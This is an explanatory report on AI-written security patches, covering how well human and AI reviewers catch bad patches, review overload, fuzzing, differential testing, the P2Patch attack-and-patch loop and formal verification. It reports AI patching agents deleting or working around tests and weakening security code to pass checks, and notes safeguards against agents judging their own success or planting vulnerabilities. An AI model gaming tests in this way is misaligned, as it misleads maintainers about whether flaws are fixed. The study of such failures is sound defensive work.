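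At least four findings on the public list of Glasswing vulnerabilities have two CVE numbers each. They are in open62541, the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop software FreeRDP and the operating system FreeBSD. A second number can mean that the first fix was incomplete, as with Electron, but there are also harmless explanations. Two authorities may have numbered the same flaw, or one finding may combine two separate errors, as the FreeBSD one seems to. For the other three, Anthropic gives the same description under both numbers, so someone would have to compare the patches to learn whether the first was incomplete. Even if it was, the maintainers may have written it rather than an AI.

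The choice of projects also makes the results look better than they would for other projects. Maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, and the organisers choose among them. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library with one part-time maintainer may be just as important to a power company, but its maintainer is less likely to apply, to notice a subtle mistake in a proposed patch, or to have time to correct it.

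## How well reviewers catch bad patches, and how many they can check

A maintainer can merge a bad patch because the mistake is too hard to spot even in a careful reading, or because nobody had time to read carefully. More reviewers would solve only the second problem.

### What reviewers find in experiments

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. They planted one security flaw in the code and did not tell participants that the study was about security. For 80 participants the flaw was SQL injection, where the program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker can change what the command does. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted any number a user entered, including negative numbers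 that worked in the user's favour. The code they reviewed contained everything they needed to find the flaw.

Of these reviewers, 65% found the SQL injection and 21% found the unchecked number. The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 never found the flaw.

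Both flaws come from using input without checking it, but SQL injection is a textbook example. Many of the reviewers who found it said it was common or that they had seen it before. AI-written patches can contain the less well-known kind, like the Wireshark patches that relied on the length stated in a packet.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether telling reviewers from the start that security matters helps. They gave 150 participants a 160-line change that registered users with a web service. The change had two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file after a database error, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

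| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The instruction alone raised detection of the logged password from 3% to 46% and of MD5 from 21% to 61%. Neither checklist significantly improved on that. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to notice the logged password, but time made no clear difference for MD5, which people mostly missed because they didn't know it was unsafe.

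A maintainer who opens a security patch already knows that it concerns security, so the groups given the security instruction are the fairer comparison. Around half of the reviewers in those groups missed the logged password, and about four in ten missed MD5. Maintainers also know their own code, unlike volunteers in an online experiment. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

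However, both flaws were in the lines under review. To find the hole that an incomplete patch leaves, a reviewer often has to think of places the patch doesn't touch. Reviewers could therefore miss incomplete security patches more often than they missed these flaws.

### Do reviewers trust AI too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because it looks authoritative. AI-written patches could easily trigger it, since they tend to have tidy code and confidently worded descriptions.

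Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The survey covered how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests passed. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52% said they were likely to accept a person's work and 20% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, only 8% said they were likely to accept a person's work and 5% an AI's. The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation.

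Reviewers may not act the way they say they do. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Developers who did not own the code got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This could reflect automation bias, but the changes may have been simple or the reviewers busy.

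*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites two experiments, with 47 and 58 participants, that had conflicting results on how much people over-trust AI-written code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, report the same pattern and suggest that AI support can draw reviewers' attention to the easier problems. This risk differs from over-trust, because a reviewer can disagree with half of the AI's comments and still spend the whole session on the lines it pointed to.

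### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

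The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. Automated review filled much of the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

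The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

This looks more like overload than automation bias. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

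Meanwhile, the merge rate barely changed, and reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The drop in reverts is weak evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because developers revert a change only when they notice a problem. In Li and Paxson's study, incomplete security patches typically took about six months to get a second fix. AI-authored pull requests at this company increased most steeply after November 2025, so developers would have noticed many of the security defects in them only after the data ended.

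The share of reverts fell even though reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, because all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code. They also had no data on security incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

The company sells customer-support software, and AI raised output mainly in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Kernels and control software are mostly old code, so AI may not raise their own developers' output as much. But their maintainers also receive work from outside, and some had so much of it that they asked Anthropic to slow down its Glasswing reports.

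The pattern is milder at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI involvement, the same share as before coding agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it.

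### Who pays for the review

Coding agents have made patches easier to write, but a person still has to confirm that each one is correct. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited some of the respondents from reviewers in projects known to receive AI-written pull requests, so the share across all projects is probably lower.

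The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves out and the reviewer then has to supply. Many reviewers now refuse to supply these. Before they start on an AI-written request, two thirds of reviewers want the tests to pass, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. About 65% postpone or skip requests with vague descriptions, and about half do so when a request is very large or changes behaviour without adding tests.

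The most popular condition does little for security patches, because plausible patches pass the available tests by definition, and an AI can write a clear description of a wrong fix. Some respondents asked for evidence that is harder to produce without understanding the flaw, such as a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards, an account of the possible attacks, or a plan for undoing the change. This moves some of the work back to the contributor, but the reviewer still has to check that the test covers more than the reported attack.

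### What happens when patches arrive faster than reviews

Suppose a project receives 25 patches a day and each needs two hours of review. It has three reviewers, who can each spend four hours a day on this work. The patches need 50 hours of review a day and the reviewers have 12, so they finish 6 patches and the other 19 join a backlog. After 20 working days, 380 patches are waiting, and a new patch at the end of the queue would wait about 63 working days. The project would need 13 reviewers to keep up.

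Reviewing a patch may take less than two hours. The security experts who checked AI-written patches from the AI Cyber Challenge took about a week to review 50 to 60 of them, or roughly 45 minutes each. At that speed, the three reviewers would finish 16 patches a day, and the backlog would still grow by 9 a day.

The project could instead shorten reviews to 29 minutes per patch to fit the time available. The harm from this depends on how much more reviewers miss when they hurry, which these experiments did not measure directly. For illustration, assume that 5 of the 25 patches are bad and that reviewers never reject a good one. Assume also that a full review catches 60% of bad patches, about the same as the better results in the 2022 experiment, and that a hurried review catches 30%.

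| Result per day | Two hours per patch | 29 minutes per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patches reviewed | 6 | 25 |
| Patches added to the backlog | 19 | 0 |
| Good patches merged | 4.8 | 20 |
| Bad patches merged | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Bad patches as a share of those merged | 9% | 15% |

Hurried review lets through about seven times as many bad patches but also merges four times as many good ones, so neither policy is clearly safer. A merged patch that fails to close its flaw leaves the software about as exposed as it would be if the patch were still waiting for review, except that people now believe the flaw is gone. A patch that breaks the program or opens a new hole is worse than no patch. This difference seems to matter, because in PatchBench the strongest agents' patches failed more often by damaging the program's behaviour than by leaving the flaw open.

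### Review by a second model

A second AI model can review every patch for very little money, so its value depends on how many bad patches it catches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid about 9 cents per review for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than half a cent for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed, but the AI reviewers did not have this information. The best one, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the open-source cases. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, reached 47.7%.

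Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those they discovered only afterwards. All the bugs in the second group had got through whatever review the projects did, so an AI reviewer can add to human review even if it misses bugs that people would catch.

AI reviewers found fewer bugs in pull requests that were bug fixes, in large changes, and where the bug depended on code elsewhere in the project. This is relevant to security patches, which are bug fixes and many of which fail because of code elsewhere. Detection also dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the project. Industrial control software is likely to have the same problem. The main score doesn't count false alarms, which take up human reviewers' time.

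Shen, Zhang and Wang tested something closer to the problem of plausible patches, using 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, that had all passed the original tests. Stricter tests and a check of every label showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, and could run the code and write their own tests. The reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches at the best setting and 78% at the worst. Across all settings, the models rejected correct patches in about 9% of reviews.

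The label is debatable for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, because the original bug report may not require what the stricter test checks, and a reviewer could reasonably accept such a patch. None of the patches was chosen as a security fix. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software sends every change through an AI reviewer, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad.

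An AI reviewer that did equally well on security patches would help but would not be enough. If 100 patches passed their tests and 40 of them were wrong, which is close to the share that experts found for Claude Code in 2025, the reviewer would accept 18 of the wrong patches and about 55 of the correct ones. Roughly a quarter of the accepted patches would be wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang also cite an earlier study in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time on security patches designed to deceive it.

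AI reviewers on GitHub often make unhelpful comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on and that maintainers closed without merging. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. The researchers identified important problems partly by keywords, so they may have missed some useful comments. Maintainers merged fewer of the requests that only automated tools had reviewed, but this may be because they ignored requests that didn't interest them.

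### When reviewers share a blind spot

Adding another AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 45% of bad patches. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20% of bad patches will get past both. If they always miss the same patches, 45% will still get through.

The Copy Fail grades in the 1Password study show that models from different companies can make the same mistake, since one faulty official fix misled models from two of them.

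Ordinary reviews can go wrong in the same way, because the AI reviewer usually works from the same bug report, description and tests as the AI that wrote the patch. If the report names the wrong cause, both may accept it. Yang and colleagues saw AI reviewers rely on misleading descriptions and code comments. The reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Opus 5 ran code in only about 10% of its steps. A reviewer that only reads the code may repeat the patch writer's mistaken assumption, which running the program could expose.

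Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often check code from a model by the same company. A different company's model should share fewer of the first model's errors, but it may have learned from much of the same public code. Both models also lack the same outside knowledge. If neither has seen the rules for an industrial camera protocol, neither can tell that a patch breaks them.

### Reading flagged patches or reading them all

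Tim Jarrett, a vice president at the security company Veracode, told CyberScoop that teams should review an AI-written patch before accepting it, as they would any other code change. He conceded that people may not be able to keep up, so some review has to be automatic, preferably with a different tool from the one that wrote the patch. He said that 90 percent of the time, the human check might just be asking whether the automatic review looked good. People would then concentrate on the cases where something was still wrong.

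In the queue example, if the cross-check performed like the best AI reviewer in the Django study and raised false alarms 9% of the time, it would flag 2.75 of the 5 bad patches and about 1.8 of the 20 good ones each day. The three reviewers could spend two hours on each flagged patch and still have almost three hours left.

But the cross-check would let 2.25 bad patches a day through unflagged. If the reviewers caught 60% of the flagged bad patches, they would miss another 1.1. The total of about 3.4 is barely below the 3.5 that a hurried review of everything would miss. In practice the reviewers should do better than 60%, because a flag can show them where to look, and most rejections in the Django study identified the actual defect. Even if they caught every flagged bad patch, though, the other 2.25 would still get through.

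Chowdhury and colleagues instead recommend that projects require human approval before each merge, and Anthropic recommends domain experts as final reviewers. In the example, full human review lets through only one bad patch every two days, but it leaves 19 flaws a day waiting for a fix. Experts may also approve bad patches, since experienced developers often missed planted flaws even when they were looking for them.

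Reading only flagged patches could also make reviewers worse over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that some practitioners warn that developers who review superficially never learn the code well enough to review it properly later. These are opinions rather than measurements, and practitioners disagree about whether automated review makes code more or less secure. But the concern is plausible for a small project where only one or two people understand the code.

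For a kernel, a cryptographic library or control software, an expert should read every security patch, because one bad merge can reach many systems. The project therefore has to limit how many patches it accepts and start with the most dangerous flaws. Where a mistake would do less damage, reviewers can reasonably save time by reading mainly the flagged patches, but they should still read a random sample of the others to learn what the cross-check misses. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

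## Experiments with stronger automated testing

When an automated test rejects a bad patch, a tired reviewer cannot approve it. Many bad patches pass both a replay of the proof of concept and the project's existing tests, so researchers have tried stricter tests.

### Replaying the attack with and without the patch

A replay is easy to run, but Shen and colleagues found that judging patches by replay alone on PatchBench inflated agents' success rates by an average factor of 1.83 compared with the full set of tests.

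Iranmanesh and colleagues record one of three results for each run: the attack worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Inconclusive runs do not count in the patch's favor, so a timeout or failed build is not treated as a blocked attack.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM researchers, describes a system that searches code for flaws resembling ones already fixed in other projects, tries to build a working attack for each, and drafts a patch. The system replays the attack on the patched program, then adds a control by removing the patch and replaying the attack again. The attack has to fail with the patch and succeed without it. If it fails both times, something in the test environment has changed, so the first failure is not evidence that the patch works.

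The researchers say this control also prevents a broken build from passing as a fix, but that is true only if something other than the patch broke the build. If the patch broke it, the attack fails with the patch and succeeds without it, just as it would for a good fix. A maintainer therefore also has to confirm that the patched program builds and runs. The 2016 plexus-utils fix would have passed this control too, because both runs use the same single attack.

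### The project's own tests

A project's test suite catches patches that break the behaviour it covers, but often there is no usable suite. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go, provides ready-to-run environments for 230 of them. *ExploreRepair* (2026) found 176 cases with both an attack and a test suite, but dropped seven because the test files didn't compile.

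The shortage is worse for backports, which are patches adapted to older versions of a program, like the ones Red Hat makes for banks. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) starts from 634 cases, including 179 in which an official fix changed at least one test file. The program built, the test ran, the attack worked and the official fix passed in only 45 of those 179. A tool called PortGPT produced patches that blocked the attack and passed the test in 36 of these 45 cases.

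Where a project has a test suite, running all of it can catch faulty patches that a selection of tests misses. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches that three coding agents had written for ordinary bugs in Python projects. The benchmark had run only the test files that the official fix touched. When the researchers ran every test file, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an old format. Django's existing decoding function could not read the result, and a test outside the selected files caught the error.

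The program that runs the tests can also be faulty. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, in which the patched interpreter was used to help evaluate its own tests.

Developers often write new tests along with a security fix, and these can show where the root cause lies and which kind of repair the developers wanted. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the recent repair systems check their patches against these tests. The paper's benchmark, PVBench, includes this check. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite PVBench as evidence that counting a patch as successful when it blocks the attack and passes the older functional tests overstates how often repair succeeds.

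A correct patch may still fail one of these new tests because, according to Yu and colleagues, the tests can also encode coding styles and conventions that a good patch might not follow. The larger problem for maintainers is that the tests become available only after a person has fixed the flaw. They are useful for comparing agents, but nobody has them when an AI-generated patch is the first fix. A maintainer could get some of the same benefit by writing a test before looking at the patch.

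### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can cover a whole project quickly and flag dangerous patterns that never cause a crash, such as a user's text reaching a system command. But somebody has to write a rule for each pattern, and many warnings flag harmless code. A warning that disappears after a patch is weak evidence of a repair, because the flaw may remain in a form the tool doesn't detect.

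A clean scan is also weak evidence. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues ran five AI-assisted scanning set-ups, including two of their own, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL. They compared the results with 64 vulnerabilities that the wolfSSL developers had disclosed in the next three releases. The best set-up pointed to the right function for 33 of the 64. Together, the five found 43 and missed 21. Scanning only a patch and the code around it is easier, but incomplete fixes often leave the vulnerability in code that the patch didn't change.

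### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing tests a patch against attacks that nobody has written down. Wang and colleagues, who developed the repair agent Kumushi, ran a fuzzer for twelve hours on each of 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The fuzzer altered the original attack and collected variants that caused a crash. A patch passed only if it stopped all of these variants. Graduate students with security training then read the Kumushi and Codex patches that passed. GPT-5.2 generated all the patches.

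| Agent | Passed the replay and the project's tests | Failed fuzzing | Survived fuzzing | Survivors judged to fix only the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 174 | 21 | 153 | 34 |
| Kumushi | 175 | 23 | 152 | 23 |
| PatchAgent | 154 | 26 | 128 | not assessed |

Fuzzing rejected between 12% and 17% of the patches that had passed the usual two tests. Of the patches that also passed fuzzing, the students thought that 22% of Codex's and 15% of Kumushi's left the underlying defect in place. The two agents scored nearly the same in fuzzing, but the students, who did not know which agent had written which patch, preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39.

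The students found edits unrelated to the flaw in 33 of the Codex patches and 43 of the Kumushi patches. A harmless extra edit shouldn't fail the tests, but a maintainer still has to read it.

A fuzzer also needs a signal that something has gone wrong. For memory errors, a sanitizer provides one by halting the program. When an attacker injects a command or writes a file outside the permitted folder, the program appears to run normally, so someone has to define what the fuzzer should check for. Even memory flaws can have silent effects. Shen and colleagues describe a compiler flaw much like the one in mruby, which an agent patched only where the crash occurred. Other inputs produced malformed programs without causing a crash, both before and after the patch.

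### Finding differences without knowing which behaviour is right

Differential testing can reveal silent errors like these, because it looks for any difference in behaviour between two versions of a program. Wang, Pradel and Liu built a tool for this, PatchDiff, and used it on the same 877 patches. It works as follows:

1. It finds functions that run the patched code and that the developers' own tests call directly.
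2. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, the agent's patch, the official patch and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each such test 20 times on both versions, to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, and the developers' full set of tests had missed 215 of these. One patch was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the official version rejected and the agent's version accepted.

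That patch was clearly wrong, because SymPy is supposed to reject such points. Most of the differences were much harder to judge. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined a sample of 77 suspicious patches by hand, with the bug report and the official fix in front of them:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the bug, and six fixed only part of the bug. For two thirds of the sample, the researchers could see that two versions behaved differently but could not tell whether the agent's version was acceptable. For example, the bug report might not cover the input, or the input might be one that no user should supply. More computing power would have produced more differences for the researchers to judge.

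Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of the 877 patches were wrong, counting only the certain cases. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

PatchDiff also needs an official patch to compare with, and a newly reported vulnerability doesn't have one. A maintainer can compare the patched program with the unpatched one instead. The two should behave identically on harmless inputs, so any difference there needs an explanation. But somebody has to decide which inputs are harmless. An odd sensor message could be an attack or could come from an old device that the plant relies on.

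### P2Patch attacks its own patches

Fuzzing and differential testing usually examine a finished patch. P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, uses attacks on each patch to improve the next one. One agent writes exploits and another writes patches. They start from a description of the flaw and where it lies in the code, without its CVE number, the official fix or access to the web. In outline:

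```
find an exploit that works on the vulnerable program
save it as the first item on the list
patch until that exploit fails

repeat up to 4 times:
    look for a different exploit that works on the patched program
    if none works: stop
    add the new exploit to the list
    patch until the new exploit and the first one both fail

replay the whole list; reject the patch if any exploit works
run the regression tests
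```

An exploit goes on the list only if it works when a separate control program runs it, so neither agent can decide for itself whether it succeeded. The control program also undoes any changes the patcher makes to the exploits or the attacker makes to the product's code. Otherwise, the attacker could add a vulnerability that is easy to exploit. Exploits stay on the list permanently, so a patch cannot close one path by reopening another.

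A regression test failure counts against a patch only if a comparison with the original version shows that the patch caused it. Two people then read each finished patch without knowing which model or set-up had produced it. Scoring comes last and uses attacks that people wrote separately and the agents never saw.

In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, P2Patch used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and patcher. In 41 runs, the attacker found at least one new exploit after the patch had blocked the first, for a total of 68. Later rounds succeeded about as often as the first, although few runs got that far. Four runs were still producing new exploits when they reached the limit. Some of the 68 may be variations on earlier exploits, because the system checked that each one worked but not how different it was.

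The held-out attacks were in two sets. One contained 324 attacks that the official fix blocks, covering all 101 vulnerabilities. The other contained 66 attacks that still work after the official fix, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities. The table gives the average share of attacks blocked per vulnerability, counted as zero where a set-up produced no accepted patch.

| Set-up | Attacks the official fix blocks | Attacks the official fix misses |
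|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no exploit | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Patch must block one exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Patch must also survive new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from repeatedly attacking the patch, which improved the result for 10 vulnerabilities in the first set and 7 in the second, and made none worse. Nearly all of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds, and the fourth improved neither average.

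On the attacks that the official fix blocks, P2Patch did better than a single attempt for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for 3, and the same for the other 81. It cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt. Iranmanesh and colleagues calculate that P2Patch gains one net improvement for about every seven vulnerabilities in this set, so each net improvement cost roughly $12 extra. That would be very cheap for a project that protects a power grid or a payment system.

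The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method:

| Model | Accepted patches, of 101 | Runs with a new exploit | Official-fix attacks blocked | Other attacks blocked | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

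GLM 5.2 had the best final patches even though its attacker broke more intermediate patches than any other model's. A low number of new exploits can mean that the patches are good or that the attacker is weak. Each model attacked its own patches, so the attacker may have missed the same flaws as the patcher. A project that finds no new exploit should therefore be cautious about concluding that its patch is safe, particularly if it used a cheap model.

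The held-out attacks exposed large gaps when the researchers compared repair systems. LoopRepair, which checks its patches against a single crashing input, accepted its own patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. The researchers could score 39 of the 40, and in only 10 of those did LoopRepair's patch block every attack that the official fix blocks. The comparison is between whole systems with different inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

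P2Patch also leaves a project with working exploits that it has to keep secret. The researchers have withheld 30 of the 66 exploits that get past official fixes, because they could not confirm that the affected projects had fixed the vulnerabilities.

### What still gets through

With a single attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked every tested attack that the official fix stops for 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities. With P2Patch, it did so for 76. The number of vulnerabilities left with a known hole or without an accepted patch fell by just under a third, from 36 to 25. Of the 98 patches that P2Patch accepted, 22 still let through at least one attack that the official fix stops.

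The fuzzing experiment had similar results, though it defined failure differently. If the students' judgements are right, twelve hours of fuzzing caught 21 of the 55 faulty Codex patches that had passed the usual tests, and 23 of the 46 from Kumushi. Each of these methods removed roughly a third to a half of the bad patches that weaker tests had missed, and about 15% to 22% of the patches that passed still had a recognisable weakness.

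Combining the methods should do better, especially with newer models. None of these experiments ran every check on the same patches, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. The gains would probably overlap, because an attacking agent is also likely to find the attacks that a fuzzer finds easily.

Human-written attacks also got past 40 of the 101 official fixes in the P2Patch experiment. That is a much higher share than the 6% to 12% of human patches that earlier studies found defective by looking for later corrections. This suggests that those studies missed many incomplete fixes. However, the researchers call the 40 cases candidate gaps, and they could determine what later happened to only 23 gaps that clearly fell within the scope of the original vulnerability. Projects later closed 14 of those, and 9 were still open in August 2026.

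Across both sets of attacks, 390 in total, the official fixes block 83%, P2Patch with Haiku about 77%, and a single attempt about 66%. The exact percentages depend on how many attacks of each kind the researchers wrote. Still, the comparison is closer to like-for-like than most because all the patches faced the same attacks, and in it a small model with good testing is not far behind the developers.

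A correct patch must do more than block attacks. In the P2Patch experiment, human reviewers who had not yet seen any held-out results rejected 26 of the 92 GPT-5.6-luna patches that had passed every automated check. Their reasons included unintended changes to the program's behaviour, weakened security code and tests that the agent had deleted or worked around. They rejected only one of Haiku's 99 such patches. A better model leaves reviewers much less to catch, but a maintainer who sees only a list of passed tests cannot tell whether a model's patches are more like GPT-5.6-luna's or Haiku's.

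## What formal proof can guarantee about a patch

A fuzzer or an AI agent can try many attacks and still miss an input that would get through. Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a formal specification, which states exactly what the code must do and for which inputs. The proof covers all of those inputs, including any that testing missed. A program called a proof checker confirms every step, so a maintainer has to trust the specification but not the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

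### A function that copies a message

The function below copies a message of `len` bytes into a buffer, a block of memory with room for `cap` bytes. Before the patch, it copied the whole message even if the buffer was too small.

```c
// requires: buf has room for cap bytes, msg holds len bytes,
//           and the two do not overlap
// ensures:  the result is at most cap, and no memory outside
//           the first cap bytes of buf has changed
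size_t copy_message(uint8_t *buf, size_t cap,
                    const uint8_t *msg, size_t len)
{
    if (len > cap) len = cap;    // the patch
    memcpy(buf, msg, len);
    return len;
}
```

The calling code has to satisfy the precondition (the `requires` lines), and the function then has to satisfy the postcondition (the `ensures` lines). On a 64-bit computer, `len` and `cap` have more possible combinations than anyone could test, but the proof needs only two cases. If `len` is at most `cap`, the message fits. If `len` is larger, the patch reduces it to `cap`, and that many bytes fit too. Without the patch, the proof fails in the second case.

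Suppose an AI-written patch fixes the overflow but ends with `return cap` instead of `return len`. The return value is still at most `cap` and the function still writes only inside the buffer, so the proof succeeds. But after a short message, the calling code will treat leftover bytes in the buffer as part of the message. If it sends them back over the network, an attacker can read whatever the program last stored there.

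A stronger postcondition would catch this. It could require that the result equal the smaller of `len` and `cap`, and that the buffer match the message for that many bytes. Even then, the function may cut a message short. In a 12-byte buffer, the command `SET VALVE 100` becomes `SET VALVE 10`. Someone who knows the equipment has to decide whether the function should shorten a long command or reject it.

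### Closing the flaw and changing nothing else

The proof in the copying example shows that a security property holds, namely that the function never writes outside the buffer. Such a proof rules out every attack that would violate the property, including attacks nobody has thought of. For plexus-utils, the property would have been that every extracted file lands inside the extraction folder. Nobody could have proved this for the 2016 fix, because the path through `target_EVIL` violates it.

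Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions of a program behave the same on all inputs, whereas differential testing can only compare them one input at a time. After a security patch, the old and patched programs should differ only on inputs that trigger the flaw. *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (Sarker, Satter and Bultan, 2026) defines A as the set of inputs that trigger the flaw in the old program, and D as the set of inputs on which the two programs behave differently. A secure patch must change the outcome for every input in A, so D must contain A, and ideally D equals A. A patch that makes the program halt as soon as it receives any input is also secure, but its D includes every input the program was supposed to handle.

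To find D, the researchers turn each version into a logical formula that links inputs to outputs. A solver then determines for which ranges of input the two formulas agree. They applied the method to 90 patches from Linux, the machine emulator QEMU and the video software FFmpeg, including these three:

| Patch | Inputs on which behaviour changes | Share of all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, CVE-2012-2384 | Counts above 536,870,911 | 87.5% |
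| Linux, CVE-2010-4165 | Values from 8 to 63 | 56 of about 4.3 billion |
| FFmpeg, CVE-2013-0859 | A count of 0 | One value |

Sarker and colleagues conclude that the first patch needs the most testing before release, but this is doubtful because the percentage is calculated as if every number were equally likely. Hardly any legitimate program would request half a billion clipping rectangles from the graphics driver, whereas a value such as 40 might well occur in normal use. The condition in the middle column is more useful, since a maintainer can judge whether any legitimate input satisfies it. The method also assumes that the code always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input, which is more realistic for a short function than for a network server.

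### Making a whole class of error impossible

Developers can rewrite the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust instead of proving that one flaw is gone. Rust's compiler rejects some memory errors, and runtime checks stop others before they do damage. Bounds annotations give C part of this protection by specifying each buffer's length so that the compiler can add the checks.

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a Rust rewrite of the Linux C code that reads descriptions of video formats from USB cameras. The C code had two serious memory flaws sixteen years apart, and attackers used the second, CVE-2024-53104, to unlock phones. In that flaw, the code calculated how much memory it needed and then wrote more than that. Klaus's team used AI models throughout the rewrite. When they reintroduced the flaw into both versions as a test, the C version wrote past its buffer and the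 Rust version stopped safely. In a plant controller, an unexpected stop can cause an outage, though that is usually better than letting an attacker run code.

The team therefore also wants to prove that the Rust version never stops on valid input. They have proved the central part, that the count is never too low, but the full proof still depends on four unproved steps. An AI prover found a counterexample to the team's first statement about the count, which had looked obviously true.

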